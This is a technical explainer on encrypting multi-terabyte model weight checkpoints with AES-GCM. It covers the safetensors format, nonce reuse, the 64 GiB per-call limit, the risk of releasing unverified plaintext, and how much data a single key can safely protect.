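# Encrypting very large model weight files: AES-GCM limits and streaming authenticated encryption

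## How AES-GCM works and what a weight file asks of it

AES-GCM encrypts data so that nobody can read it without the key, and decryption fails if anyone has altered it. It combines the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts 16 bytes at a time, with Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which extends AES to longer messages. David McGrew and John Viega designed GCM, and the US standards agency NIST adopted it in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), which is still in force. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced a revision that will drop the shortest authentication tags and may add a wider variant of the mode, but no draft text existed in June 2026.

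One AES-GCM call can encrypt at most about 64 GiB, and one key may be used for only a limited number of calls. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so anyone encrypting them has to split the file into pieces. Splitting it allows attacks that a single call would have prevented.

### Checkpoints and their sizes

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions or trillions of them. A checkpoint is a copy of those numbers on disk, sometimes with extra data that training needs in order to resume. Developers usually split a large checkpoint into files of manageable size, known as shards. (Sizes here are decimal unless marked otherwise: 1 GB is 10^9 bytes and 1 TB is 10^12, whereas 1 GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a GB.)

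Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB, and the file list on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows 96 shards, most of them between 16.6 and 17 GB. That is compact for the parameter count, because Moonshot stores most weights in about 4 bits each. At 16 bits per weight the same model would fill 5.6 TB. Its successor of November 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same number of parameters. Smaller shards are common too: Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page lists 64, most of 9.81 GB, and next to them an index file of 23.6 MB that maps each tensor to its shard. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix.)

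Checkpoints saved during training are larger per parameter than files that hold only the weights. Most training runs use an Adam-family optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that this optimizer state dominates the checkpoint's size. With 4 bytes for the weight and 4 for each average, a parameter takes 12 bytes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports one such checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), another model's full checkpoint was 923 GB, while the 16-bit weights that a server would load were about 225 GB.

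The running example from here on is a 2 TB checkpoint, stored either as one archive or as 400 shards of 5 GB each.

### How software reads them

A machine that runs a model rarely needs to read the whole checkpoint in order, because large models are split across many GPUs and each GPU needs only its share of the weights. In *ShuntServe* (2026), every node downloads only its own partition from remote object storage. The loader in *TensorCast* (2026) reads only the slices that each GPU needs, several at a time. On a distributed file system, this cut loading time for one 30-billion-parameter model by a factor of 60 compared with the default loader of vLLM, a popular inference engine. Other systems read everything. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes a conventional scheme in which each process goes through all the model files to pick out its own portions. Alibaba's engine instead reads the files one at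 a time and takes every tensor from each before moving to the next.

The file format that makes partial reading easy is safetensors, which *FlashBoot* (2026) calls the de facto standard for loading. A Safetensors file has three parts:

1. 8 bytes that hold a number N, the length of the header, with the least significant byte first.
2. N bytes of JSON text. For each tensor the header gives a name, a number type, a shape, and two byte offsets that mark where its data begin and end.
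3. The raw tensor data, one tensor after another.

The offsets count from the start of the data part, not from the start of the file. In a small example from the format's reference code, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, the header is `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`, which is 60 characters long. The file begins with the number 60 stored in 8 bytes, followed by the 60-byte header and 16 bytes of data (four 4-byte integers), for a total of 84 bytes.

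The reference code rejects headers larger than 100,000,000 bytes. It also requires each tensor to begin where the previous one ended, each length to match the tensor's shape and type, and the last offset to match the end of the file. These checks catch a damaged or truncated file, but they don't verify the weight values. If someone flips a bit in the data section, the file still loads normally.

After reading the header, a program can directly read one tensor, or part of one. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation recommends this for work on several GPUs. Loaders also memory-map the file, so the operating system makes it appear to be in memory and fetches each part when the program first accesses it. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that vLLM does this by default.

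*CryptoTensors* (2025) argues that encrypting an entire weight file, header included, breaks existing tools and prevents on-demand loading and memory mapping, so the header has to stay readable. Encryption does cause these problems if the file becomes one long ciphertext, but the conclusion is a bit too strong, since a loader could decrypt a separately encrypted header first and then fetch the tensors it needs. Whether or not the header is encrypted, a scheme for weight files has to let the reader decrypt *and verify* part of the file without processing the rest.

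### The attacker

Checkpoints are often stored on systems that someone else runs, or at least on different machines from the ones that use them. According to *RTP-LLM*, Alibaba keeps all its production checkpoints on an internal cloud storage system that the inference machines mount over the network.

We assume the attacker controls that storage or the network in between. They can read or replace any stored byte, delete a shard, swap two shards, or restore an older version. They can also see file names and sizes and watch which parts a loader fetches. They do not have the keys and cannot look inside the machines that encrypt and decrypt. Stolen keys, compromised inference servers, and employees with access to the decrypted weights are out of scope, and encrypting stored files does not protect against them.

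This attacker may still know something about the plaintext. Many private models start from a public one, in which case the attacker can download a file similar to the secret one. The tensor layout is often public too.

### Authenticated encryption

If an attacker can rewrite the weights, encryption must detect changes as well as hide the contents. Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) does both. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) describes it as a function with four inputs. The *key* is secret and is 128 or 256 bits long in the AES-GCM variants the paper analyses. The *nonce*, which NIST calls an initialization vector (IV), must never repeat under the same key. It need not be secret, and in ordinary AES-GCM it is 96 bits long. The *plaintext* is the message to hide. The *associated data*, typically a file identifier, stays readable, but nobody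 can change it unnoticed.

Each call to the function is an invocation. It outputs a *tag*, usually 16 bytes long, and a ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext. A 5 GB shard encrypted in a single call therefore grows by 28 bytes: 12 for the nonce, which is normally kept with the file, and 16 for the tag. Decryption takes the key, nonce, associated data, ciphertext and tag, and returns either the plaintext or an error, which Dworkin writes as FAIL. FAIL means that at least one input is wrong. Getting a plaintext back is very strong evidence that the inputs are genuine, but not proof, because a forgery can pass the check by chance.

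Standard security definitions assume a strong attacker. Günther and colleagues describe an attacker on confidentiality who can choose plaintexts and see their encryptions, and an attacker on integrity who can also submit their own ciphertexts and see the results. But the guarantee covers only one message at a time. An old ciphertext still has a valid tag, so if an attacker replaces a shard with last month's version, including its nonce and associated data, AES-GCM alone will decrypt it without an error.

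### AES-GCM step by step

AES-GCM combines data using two operations. The first is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. XORing a string with the same value twice restores the original. The second is multiplication of 16-byte blocks, written ·, in a finite field with 2^128 elements. In this field, addition is XOR, the product of two blocks is another 16-byte block, and division by any nonzero block is possible.

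For a 96-bit nonce, encryption under a key K runs as follows.

1. AES encrypts a block of 128 zero bits under K. The result is H, a secret value that is the same for every message under that key.
2. The starting counter block J₀ is the nonce, then 31 zero bits, then a single 1. Its last 32 bits serve as a counter, which now stands at 1.
3. The encrypter adds 1 to the counter, encrypts the counter block with AES, and XORs the result with the first 16 bytes of plaintext. This gives the first ciphertext block. It adds 1 again for the second block, and so on to the end, where a partial block uses only as many bytes as it needs.
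4. It pads the associated data and the ciphertext with zeros to whole blocks, and appends one more block that records both lengths. Call the resulting blocks X₁ to Xₘ. The function GHASH combines them into a single block.
5. AES encrypts J₀ itself, which step 3 skipped. This gives a mask M, and the tag is T = GHASH ⊕ M.

Step 3 is counter mode. AES generates a keystream of random-looking bytes, which is XORed with the plaintext to produce the ciphertext. A reader can decrypt any block directly by setting the counter to the right value, so counter mode on its own would suit loading a single tensor. But it doesn't protect against tampering. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the plaintext flips on decryption. In the common 16-bit formats, the top bit of a weight is its sign, so an attacker who knows the file's layout could reverse the sign of any weight without knowing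 its value.

GHASH is there to prevent this. It is a polynomial with the message blocks as coefficients and the secret H as the point of evaluation:

GHASH = X₁·H^m ⊕ X₂·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

To compute the GHASH polynomial, software starts from zero, XORs in the next block, multiplies the result by H, and repeats. A 5 GB shard has 312.5 million ciphertext blocks, so the polynomial has about that degree.

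If an attacker replaces the message but keeps the tag, the forgery succeeds only if the old and new polynomials have the same value at H, which means H is a root of their difference. A nonzero polynomial of degree m has at most m roots, and there are 2^128 possible values of H, so for the 5 GB shard the chance of success is at most about 2^28 in 2^128, or 2^-100. Dworkin similarly estimates the chance of the best such forgery as the number of blocks divided by 2^t, for a tag of t bits. This is why he considers GCM a poor match for short tags and for very long messages.

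The mask M prevents an attacker from solving for H, which would be possible if each tag were the bare value of a known polynomial at H. The masked tag looks random as long as each mask is used only once.

The decrypter repeats steps 1 to 5 on the ciphertext it received and compares the resulting tag with the one supplied. GHASH has to run over every block, whether the decrypter checks the tag before or after decrypting. So to load one 50 MB matrix from a 5 GB shard encrypted in one call, a loader must read the whole shard before it can authenticate any of it.

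### What a repeated nonce gives away

Everything above depends on the nonce being new. Let two messages P and P′ go out under the same key and the same nonce. Both start from the same J₀, so both get the same keystream Z:

C = P ⊕ Z and C′ = P′ ⊕ Z, therefore C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

If two files are encrypted with the same key and nonce, XORing their ciphertexts, C and C′, cancels the keystream and gives an attacker the XOR of the two plaintexts without the key. Recovering ordinary text from that XOR takes some guesswork, but recovering weights may take none. If P is a copy of a public model and P′ is a private fine-tune with the same layout, then C ⊕ C′ ⊕ P equals P′. If the two files are successive checkpoints of one run, the XOR is zero wherever a tensor did not change, so the attacker can see which layers the developer froze.

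The damage to authentication goes further. The same J₀ also means the same mask M. Take the smallest case, two messages of one block each, without associated data. The last block fed into GHASH, call it L, records the lengths and is the same for both, so the tags are

T = C₁·H^2 ⊕ L·H ⊕ M

T′ = C₁′·H^2 ⊕ L·H ⊕ M

XOR them, and both L·H and M drop out:

T ⊕ T′ = (C₁ ⊕ C₁′)·H^2

The attacker can see everything in this equation except H. Dividing by C₁ ⊕ C₁′ and taking the square root gives H, because every element of this field has exactly one square root. Longer messages give a polynomial of higher degree, again with known coefficients and with H among its roots. Standard algorithms find the roots, and the attacker can test each candidate by attempting a forgery. For two full shards of 5 GB, the degree is in the hundreds of millions, so finding the roots takes substantial computation, but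 far less than searching through 2^128 keys.

Once an attacker knows H, they can forge messages under that key. H depends on the key and not the nonce, so even messages whose nonces never repeated can be forged. Given any ciphertext with its associated data and tag, the attacker computes GHASH and XORs it with the tag to get the mask M for that nonce. They can then write a new ciphertext, compute its GHASH and XOR it with M to get a valid tag. If they know the original plaintext, they can make the shard decrypt to anything of the same length, such as weights with a backdoor. If the 400 shards share a key, one nonce collision between two of them exposes all 400 to forgery. Dworkin treats nonce uniqueness as almost as important as key secrecy, which seems about right.

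Nonces repeat more often because of ordinary engineering mistakes than by chance. If 400 workers each encrypt one shard under a common key, and each starts its own nonce counter at zero, all 400 shards get the same nonce. To prevent repeats, Dworkin's rules for counters require that each device have its own fixed part of the nonce and that it not reuse a value after losing power. A job that crashes and resumes from an old saved counter breaks the second rule. Random nonces avoid this bookkeeping but lower the number of messages a key may encrypt. For applications that cannot guarantee fresh nonces, Günther and colleagues point to AES-GCM-SIV, a related cipher that tolerates limited reuse.

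## What one AES-GCM call can encrypt

The 32-bit counter in AES-GCM limits how much data one nonce can cover. Dworkin defines the counter modulo 2^32, so it returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295.

### Where 64 GiB comes from

With a 96-bit nonce, the tag mask M uses the counter value 1 and the data start at 2. Plaintext block i uses the value i + 1, so block 2^32 − 2 uses the highest value, 2^32 − 1. The next block would get the value 0.

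GCM leaves counter value 0 unused for a good reason. If the nonce is all zeros, as it will be for the first file when a program counts its nonces up from zero, the counter block with value 0 is 128 zero bits. Encrypting that block produces H, the secret on which all authentication under the key depends.

Without 0 and 1, one call has 2^32 − 2 blocks of 128 bits:

(2^32 − 2) × 128 = 2^39 − 256 bits = 2^36 − 32 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes

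One AES-GCM call can encrypt at most 32 bytes less than 64 GiB of plaintext, or about 68.7 GB. Associated data doesn't count toward this limit because it doesn't use the block counter, and its own limit of 2^64 − 1 bits is too high to matter.

Two sources state the limit slightly wrong. RFC 5116, the 2008 internet standard that defines a common interface for AEAD ciphers, gives 2^36 − 31 bytes, which is one byte too many because the extra byte would need the counter value 0. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, reported the mistake, and the erratum's status is still "Reported". Langley, in *crypto/cipher*, added a length check to the Go programming language and described the maximum as 64 GiB − 64, although the code has the right number.

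Confusing bits with bytes is a bigger mistake. In 2025 a programmer asked why the C++ library Crypto++ refused to encrypt a 75 GB file, having read that the limit was 2^39 − 256, "a bit less than 550GB". Jeff (2025) replied on the library's mailing list that the figure is in bits. The limit is therefore about 69 GB, and the file was about 6 GB over it.

### What happens past the limit

If the software doesn't check the length, it keeps encrypting past the limit without reporting an error. GHASH does not use the counter and still works on longer messages, so the call produces a tag. The same software will later decrypt the file correctly and accept that tag.

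The keystream, however, starts to repeat:

| Plaintext block | First byte at offset | Counter value | Keystream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | new |
| 2^32 − 2 | 68,719,476,688 | 2^32 − 1 | new (last permitted block) |
| 2^32 − 1 | 68,719,476,704 | 0 | new, but equal to H if the nonce is all zeros |
| 2^32 | 68,719,476,720 | 1 | the tag mask M |
| 2^32 + 1 | 68,719,476,736 | 2 | same as block 1 |

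From there on, every block shares its keystream with the block exactly 64 GiB before it.

An attacker who knows the 16 plaintext bytes just before the 64 GiB mark, perhaps because they belong to a tensor copied unchanged from a public model, can XOR them with the ciphertext to get the tag mask M. XORing M with the tag gives the GHASH value. The GHASH key H is then a root of a polynomial whose coefficients the attacker knows. This attack needs only one message, whereas the attack on a repeated nonce needs two.

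For the 2 TB archive, the polynomial would have a degree of about 125 billion and its coefficients would fill 2 TB, so finding the roots would be a very large computation. For a file only slightly over the limit, the degree would be about 4.3 billion. If the nonce is all zeros, the attacker can skip the root-finding, because also knowing the 16 plaintext bytes of the previous block gives H directly.

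The repeated keystream is a more direct threat to the weights. The archive is 29.1 times as long as the keystream, so each piece of keystream would encrypt 29 or 30 different pieces of the archive. An attacker who knows one of those pieces can read all the others. Suppose the archive opens with a 1 MB header that the attacker can reconstruct from the model's public layout. XORing the header with its ciphertext gives 1 MB of keystream, which decrypts the 29 other megabytes that begin at multiples of 64 GiB. If 1 GB of the weights were unchanged from a public model, they would expose at least 28 GB of the rest.

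Even an attacker who knows no plaintext can compute the XOR of any two plaintext pieces that share keystream. Trained weights are mostly small numbers, so the bits that encode their magnitude take few different values. With 29 or 30 samples encrypted under each part of the keystream, an attacker could probably guess many of those bits.

### Where libraries stop

Most major libraries now enforce the limit. OpenSSL counts the bytes in each message, and in Flutter's copy of its source code, both encryption and decryption return an error once the count exceeds 2^36 − 32 bytes. Go's standard library has the same limit. Its encryption function halts the program with the error "message too large for GCM", while decryption returns an error.

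GnuTLS, another widely used library, had no such check until 2022. *Input size for AES-GCM is not limited* (Moriš, 2022) reports finding no limit in the code and describes a test that encrypted more than 64 GiB in many small calls. Every call succeeded, but they would have succeeded even with a check, because the limit applies to each message and each call encrypted a separate message. A developer pointed this out and agreed that the check was missing. That developer's patch, described in *Limit input size for AES-GCM according to SP800-38D* (Ueno, 2022), counts the bytes encrypted since the program last set a key or nonce and makes encryption fail when the count passes the limit. Version 3.7.7, released on 28 July 2022, included the patch. It doesn't check decryption, so someone who opens an oversized file encrypted with an older version gets no warning that its keystream repeats. Jansson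 (2019) had already added a similar count to openSUSE's copy of NSS, Mozilla's encryption library.

Some software imposes much lower limits that are unrelated to the counter. The main AES-GCM class in Python's *cryptography* package raises an error above 2^31 − 1 bytes, or about 2.1 GB, according to the package's page on *Authenticated encryption*, so it can't encrypt a 5 GB shard in one call. The package's lower-level interface, which takes a message in pieces, also enforces a maximum, according to a test in Debian's *test_aes_gcm.py*. Java programs often run into the 2.1 GB limit as well, because a Java array can hold at most 2^31 − 1 elements and a function that takes the whole message as one byte array can't accept more.

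Programs often run out of memory before they reach the 64 GiB limit. Langley thought Go programs would hardly ever reach it, because Go's interface takes the message as a single buffer. In Go's *affected/package* issue, a user complained that a machine with 3 GB of memory could not encrypt files larger than 250 MB. The only advice they had received was to split the file, encrypt the pieces separately and merge them. They objected that each piece would then have its own tag.

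### When the limit matters

The 2 TB archive needs at least 30 calls at the full limit, or 932 with Python's main AES-GCM class. A 5 GB shard uses about 7% of the full limit, so it fits in one call. The 17 GB shards of Kimi K3 also fit easily. A developer who shards checkpoints and uses OpenSSL may therefore never see the error.

Encrypting each shard in one call stays within AES-GCM's counter limit, but it causes a problem when someone reads the shard back.

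### One tag for the whole message

A reader can't check the tag of a 5 GB shard until the last byte arrives. Until then, it must either hold back all the plaintext or use plaintext that may be forged.

Holding back the plaintext until the tag is verified takes memory and time. At 1 GB per second, the reader waits 5 seconds for a 5 GB shard, or 69 seconds for a message of the maximum size, before it can pass on any tensors. A loader that reads eight such shards in parallel needs 40 GB of buffers. A failed check doesn't show where the damage is, so one flipped bit means fetching the whole shard again.

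The reader can save memory by reading the shard once to verify the tag, keeping only a few bytes of state, and then reading it again to decrypt it.

This fails against an attacker who controls the storage, because they can serve the genuine shard on the first pass and an altered one on the second. To prevent this, the reader would have to copy the ciphertext to a disk it trusts during the first pass and decrypt from there. That is reasonable on a machine with plenty of local storage, but it doesn't remove the wait before the first tensor.

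### Releasing unverified plaintext

Some interfaces let a program use the plaintext before the tag has been checked. OpenSSL's decryption function writes plaintext into the caller's buffer as it goes, and the program checks the tag in a separate call at the end. The documentation of Python's piecewise interface, *Symmetric encryption*, warns that programs must not use the decrypted data before that final step, but the interface does not enforce this. Go returns nothing until the check is complete and erases its output if the check fails, so it needs the whole message in memory.

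Andreeva, Bogdanov and colleagues, in *How to Securely Release Unverified Plaintext in Authenticated Encryption* (2014), were the first to define security for decryption that releases plaintext before verifying the tag. They note that a system may do this because a device has too little memory for the whole plaintext or because an application needs the data in real time. Their model splits decryption into one function that always returns a plaintext and another that reports whether the tag is valid, and the attacker can use both.

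In this security model, AES-GCM is no better than plain counter mode at keeping data secret. The attacker submits any ciphertext C with a nonce N and sees the resulting plaintext P, even though the tag is wrong. P ⊕ C is the keystream for N, which decrypts every other ciphertext with that nonce, including the genuine file.

Andreeva and colleagues use a property called *plaintext awareness* to identify ciphers that can withstand the release of unverified plaintext. A cipher has it if a simulator without the key can imitate the decryption function so well that an attacker can't tell the difference, which means that unverified plaintext teaches the attacker nothing. In the weaker version, PA1, the simulator may use the messages the attacker has already had encrypted. In the stronger version, PA2, it may not. PA2 is the version that matters when the attacker wants to decrypt a ciphertext they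 already hold, as someone with access to stored weights would. GCM has neither property. Andreeva and colleagues advise against skipping verification even with a plaintext-aware cipher.

An attacker on the storage side would rarely see the plaintext, but they may see how the reader reacts to it, and that can be enough to recover it. Canvel and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on OpenSSL's implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The version of TLS encryption they attacked padded each message to a whole number of blocks. OpenSSL decrypted a message and checked its padding before verifying the message, and the time it took depended on whether the padding was correct. An attacker could send an altered ciphertext and learn one small fact about the decrypted bytes from the delay. Repeating this with different alterations recovers the plaintext. Andreeva and colleagues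 report that later work showed it is very hard to hide the cause of a decryption failure in TLS.

A weight loader that uses AES-GCM can leak plaintext much as a padding oracle does, even though GCM has no padding. Suppose the loader decrypts a Safetensors file and acts on the header before checking the tag. An attacker can flip chosen bits of the header length and watch whether the loader stops immediately or requests more data, and how much. Each attempt reveals something about the original value. The header length itself is not sensitive, but the same attack works wherever the loader's visible behaviour depends on decrypted bytes.

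Integrity is also at risk if the loader copies tensors to the GPU as they arrive and the server starts answering requests before the final check. Users then get answers from weights that the attacker may have changed, and discarding the model afterwards does not retract those answers. Andreeva and colleagues quote a warning from the organisers of CAESAR, a competition for new authenticated ciphers, that "releasing unverified plaintext to applications often means releasing it to attackers".

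### Would another cipher help?

ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common alternative to AES-GCM that doesn't use AES, also has a 32-bit block counter, but its blocks are 64 bytes instead of 16. *Symmetric encryption* counts blocks from zero and gives a limit of 256 GiB of keystream per nonce. ChaCha20-Poly1305 uses the first block to make its authentication key, which leaves 2^32 − 1 blocks for data.

AES-GCM-SIV, which tolerates limited nonce reuse, can encrypt 2^36 bytes, or exactly 64 GiB, in one call. It reserves one bit of the AES input to separate the tag calculation from the keystream, so it can use all 2^32 counter values for data.

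| Cipher | Largest message | Calls for the 2 TB archive | Limit in Python's main classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | 2^36 − 32 bytes (about 64 GiB) | 30 | 2^31 − 1 bytes |
| AES-GCM-SIV | 2^36 bytes (64 GiB) | 30 | 2^32 − 1 bytes |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 2^38 − 64 bytes (about 256 GiB) | 8 | 2^31 − 1 bytes |

ChaCha20-Poly1305 needs fewer calls, but a message of its maximum size makes the reader wait longer, because none of it can be verified until all of it has arrived. At 1 GB per second, that would take more than four and a half minutes.

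An encrypter using AES-GCM-SIV has to read the whole message before it can write the first byte of ciphertext, because it computes the tag first and derives the keystream's starting point from it. *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance* (Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is unavoidable in any cipher that fully resists nonce reuse, because every bit of the ciphertext has to depend on every bit of the plaintext. AES-GCM-SIV also computes its tag from the plaintext, not the ciphertext, so a reader can't verify a file without decrypting it first.

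Hoang and colleagues question the point of encrypting data as it arrives if the reader must hold the entire ciphertext before using any of it. They propose letting the user divide the plaintext into segments and authenticating each one, so the reader can verify and use each segment as soon as it arrives. They recommend building this on an ordinary AEAD cipher instead of designing a new one.

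## How much data one key may protect

The 64 GiB limit applies to a single call. One key can serve many calls, but each call makes an attack on that key slightly more likely to succeed. Random nonces may collide, the keystream becomes easier to distinguish from random data, and each forgery attempt has a small chance of passing the tag check. Each risk has its own formula, and whoever manages the key must replace it before any risk grows too large.

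### Nonce collisions

Suppose the software picks a random 96-bit nonce for each call. After q calls there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of nonces, and each pair matches with probability 2^-96. The chance of at least one collision is therefore about

q^2 / 2^97

Dworkin requires the chance of a repeated nonce under one key to be at most 2^-32, and limits each key to 2^32 encryption calls (about 4.3 billion) when nonces are random. At that limit, the chance is about 2^-33. The limit applies to the total calls from all machines that share the key. If 400 workers encrypt shards under one key, each could have a quota of about 10 million calls.

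The amount of data that 2^32 calls can encrypt depends on the segment size. They cover 4.5 PB with 1 MiB segments, 281 TB with 64 KiB segments, and 18 TB with 4 KiB segments.

Nonces built from a counter don't repeat if the software manages the counter correctly. For a 96-bit nonce, Dworkin suggests using 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits for its counter, which allows 2^64 calls on each device. The cap of 2^32 calls does not apply to nonces built this way.

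### Total data

Even if nonces never repeat, AES itself limits how much data one AES-GCM key can protect. Under one key, AES never turns two different input blocks into the same output block. The counter blocks all differ, so no 16-byte block of keystream repeats. Random data would eventually repeat a block, so the longer a keystream goes without a repeat, the more confident an observer can be that it isn't random.

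Encrypting s blocks in q calls takes s + q + 1 AES operations: one for each block, one for each tag mask, and one for the GHASH key H. Among N random blocks there are about N^2/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2^-128. This gives the bound that Günther and colleagues use for the attacker's *advantage* against confidentiality, which is roughly their chance of telling the ciphertext from random data:

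advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)^2 / 2^129

(Their s also includes associated data, which is tiny for a weight file.)

If p is the largest acceptable advantage, the number of blocks is limited by s + q ≤ √p · 2^64.5, ignoring the 1. With large segments, q hardly matters. For p = 2^-32, the limit is 2^48.5 blocks of 16 bytes, or 6.4 PB per key. For 2^-50 it is 12 TB, and for 2^-60 it is 390 GB. Because the limit is proportional to √p, making p 1,024 times smaller reduces the limit by a factor of 32.

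Random nonces and total data are equally limiting when segments are 1 MiB long. Such a segment has 2^16 blocks, so s is 2^16·q, and the bound on total data becomes q^2·2^32/2^129, or q^2/2^97, the same as the bound for nonce collisions. Nonce collisions are the tighter limit when segments are smaller, and total data is the tighter limit when they are larger. The two risks add up, because the bound on total data assumes that no nonce repeats.

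### What the advantage means for stolen weights

The formal definition of confidentiality uses a game in which an attacker chooses plaintexts, receives either their encryptions or random bytes, and has to say which. Winning does not help someone who wants to steal weights, since they already know that the file is an encrypted checkpoint.

The advantage limits how often a thief can succeed. Anyone with a method for extracting weights from ciphertext could use it to win the game. If the advantage is at most 2^-50, no method that only reads ciphertext can work much more often than that, unless it breaks AES itself. This limit doesn't cover attackers who can also submit altered files. Günther and colleagues point out that counter mode can't guarantee confidentiality against such attackers once forgery becomes possible.

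In practice, someone reading the ciphertext could learn far less than the ceiling suggests. No keystream block repeats, so the XOR of two ciphertext blocks never equals the XOR of their plaintexts. For each pair of blocks, this rules out only one of the 2^128 possible values of the plaintext XOR.

An attacker might know the whole 2 TB archive except for one block, and have narrowed that block to two candidates. The known plaintext reveals about 2^37 blocks of keystream. Each candidate implies a value for the missing keystream block, and the attacker can reject a candidate if its value appears elsewhere in the keystream. The chance of eliminating the incorrect candidate this way is 2^37/2^128, or 2^-91.

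John Preuß Mattsson, a cryptographer at Ericsson, worked out the most information that this effect could leak in total. His formula, which he posted in the mailing-list thread *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D* (Dworkin and Preuß Mattsson, 2025), is

σ^2 / (2^128 · ln 4) bits

for σ encrypted blocks. For 2 TB that is about 3 × 10^-17 bits. The formula is also 1.44 times the bound on the advantage (σ^2/2^129), so the two ways of measuring the risk nearly agree.

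### Forgery

For v forgery attempts on messages of up to L blocks, Günther and colleagues give

chance of a forgery ≤ 2v(L + 1) / 2^128

L appears because a longer message gives the GHASH polynomial more possible roots. The factor of 2 allows for the tag masks coming from AES and not being perfectly random. This factor holds as long as the blocks, messages and attempts under the key total less than 2^64.

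A single forgery attempt on a 1 MiB segment succeeds with probability at most 2^-111. For a 64 GiB message, the bound is 2^-95, about 65,000 times higher, but each attempt also makes the loader process that many times as much data. An attacker limited by bandwidth therefore does about equally well with either. Short segments help when the loader limits the number of failed attempts per key, as Dworkin recommends.

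Forgery is the least pressing of the three risks for stored weights. An attacker who got a loader to check forged data at 1 GB per second for a year would succeed with probability at most 2^-76. A loader should stop long before that, because a genuine file fails its check only if it is damaged.

The bound covers only the first successful forgery. According to Dworkin, each success leaks information about H and makes the next one easier, and the attacker may eventually learn H completely. *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (Preuß Mattsson, Ericsson, 2025) puts the probability of further forgeries at 1 after the first.

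Günther and colleagues give no data limit for a single ChaCha20-Poly1305 key, because the cipher's keystream blocks can repeat as random ones would. Its forgery bound is weaker than that of AES-GCM but still very small, at v(L + 1)/2^103, or 2^-87 for one attempt on a 1 MiB segment. ChaCha20-Poly1305 is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to keep one key for a long time and can guarantee unique nonces.

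### Many keys

The formulas so far are for a single key. A company with thousands of checkpoints has many keys, and an attacker may be happy to break any of them. Günther and colleagues say that the single-key limits must not be used in that situation. One safe rule is to multiply the single-key advantage by the number of keys. For AES-GCM there is also a specific bound, which covers confidentiality and forgery together:

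advantage ≤ (q + v) · L · B / 2^127

Here q is the number of messages and v the number of forgery attempts, both across all keys, L is the length of the longest message, and B is the largest number of blocks encrypted under any one key. The product q·L is the total amount of data if every message has length L. Each block can collide only with blocks encrypted under the same key, and there are at most B of these, so spreading the data over more keys lowers the bound.

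For example, a million 5 GB shards, each with its own key and cut into 1 MiB segments, make 4.8 billion messages in total, with L = 2^16 and B about 2^28.2. Without forgery attempts, the advantage is at most 2^-50.6. If one key protected the same 5 PB, the single-key bound would be 2^-32.7, about 250,000 times higher.

The multi-key bound assumes *nonce randomization*. The internet protocols TLS 1.3 and QUIC pair each key with a secret random offset and XOR it into every nonce. A file format that gives each file a fresh key and numbers its segments from zero doesn't randomize nonces, so the first segment of every file has the same nonce.

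When files have different keys but share the same initial counter block, an attacker can test one guessed key against all of them at once. If the attacker knows how each file begins, which is plausible for Safetensors headers, they can compute its first keystream block. They then encrypt the shared counter block under the guessed key and look for a match among the files' keystream blocks. With u files and o guesses, the chance of finding a key is about u·o/2^k for k-bit keys.

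For a million files, 128-bit keys and 2^80 guesses, the chance is 2^-28. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2^80 AES operations could have cost less than a million dollars in 2025. With 256-bit keys the chance falls to 2^-156, so anyone who encrypts weights with AES-256 need not worry about this attack, even if the nonces all start at zero. A format can also make part of the nonce random and keep that part fixed for each key. If the random part has at least 32 bits and a counter fills the rest, as in TLS 1.2, Günther and colleagues find similar limits under most conditions.

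### How small is small enough?

The experts agree on the formulas but not on what risk to accept.

NIST's current rules restrict nonces more tightly than the amount of data one key may protect. Dworkin calls 2^64 blocks per key a reasonable limit for most applications. At that limit, the bound on an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random data is one half, so doing so would be quite feasible for anyone who could store and process all the data. A later NIST report, which Ericsson cites, concluded that users must change the key well before 2^64 blocks.

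In draft guidance (twelfth revision, August 2026), Günther and colleagues ask each application to choose its own target for confidentiality and forgery combined, and suggest splitting it evenly between the two. Their worked examples use 2^-50, but only as an illustration. TLS 1.3 aims for less than 2^-60 for confidentiality and 2^-57 for forgery. An even split seems wasteful for stored weights, because forgery uses so little of the total.

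ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, requires a new key after 2^59 blocks, according to Ericsson. QUIC requires one after 2^35.

| Limit or target | Blocks per key | Data per key | Advantage at most | Leak at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's suggested total | 2^64 | 295 EB | 2^-1 | 0.72 |
| ANSSI's rule | 2^59 | 9.2 EB | 2^-11 | 0.0007 |
| NIST's figure for nonce repeats, applied to data | 2^48.5 | 6.4 PB | 2^-32 | 2^-31.5 |
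| Example target of Günther and colleagues | 2^39.5 | 12 TB | 2^-50 | 2^-49.5 |
| QUIC's rule | 2^35 | 550 GB | 2^-59 | 2^-58.5 |
| TLS 1.3's target | 2^34.5 | 390 GB | 2^-60 | 2^-59.5 |

(An exabyte, EB, is 10^18 bytes.)

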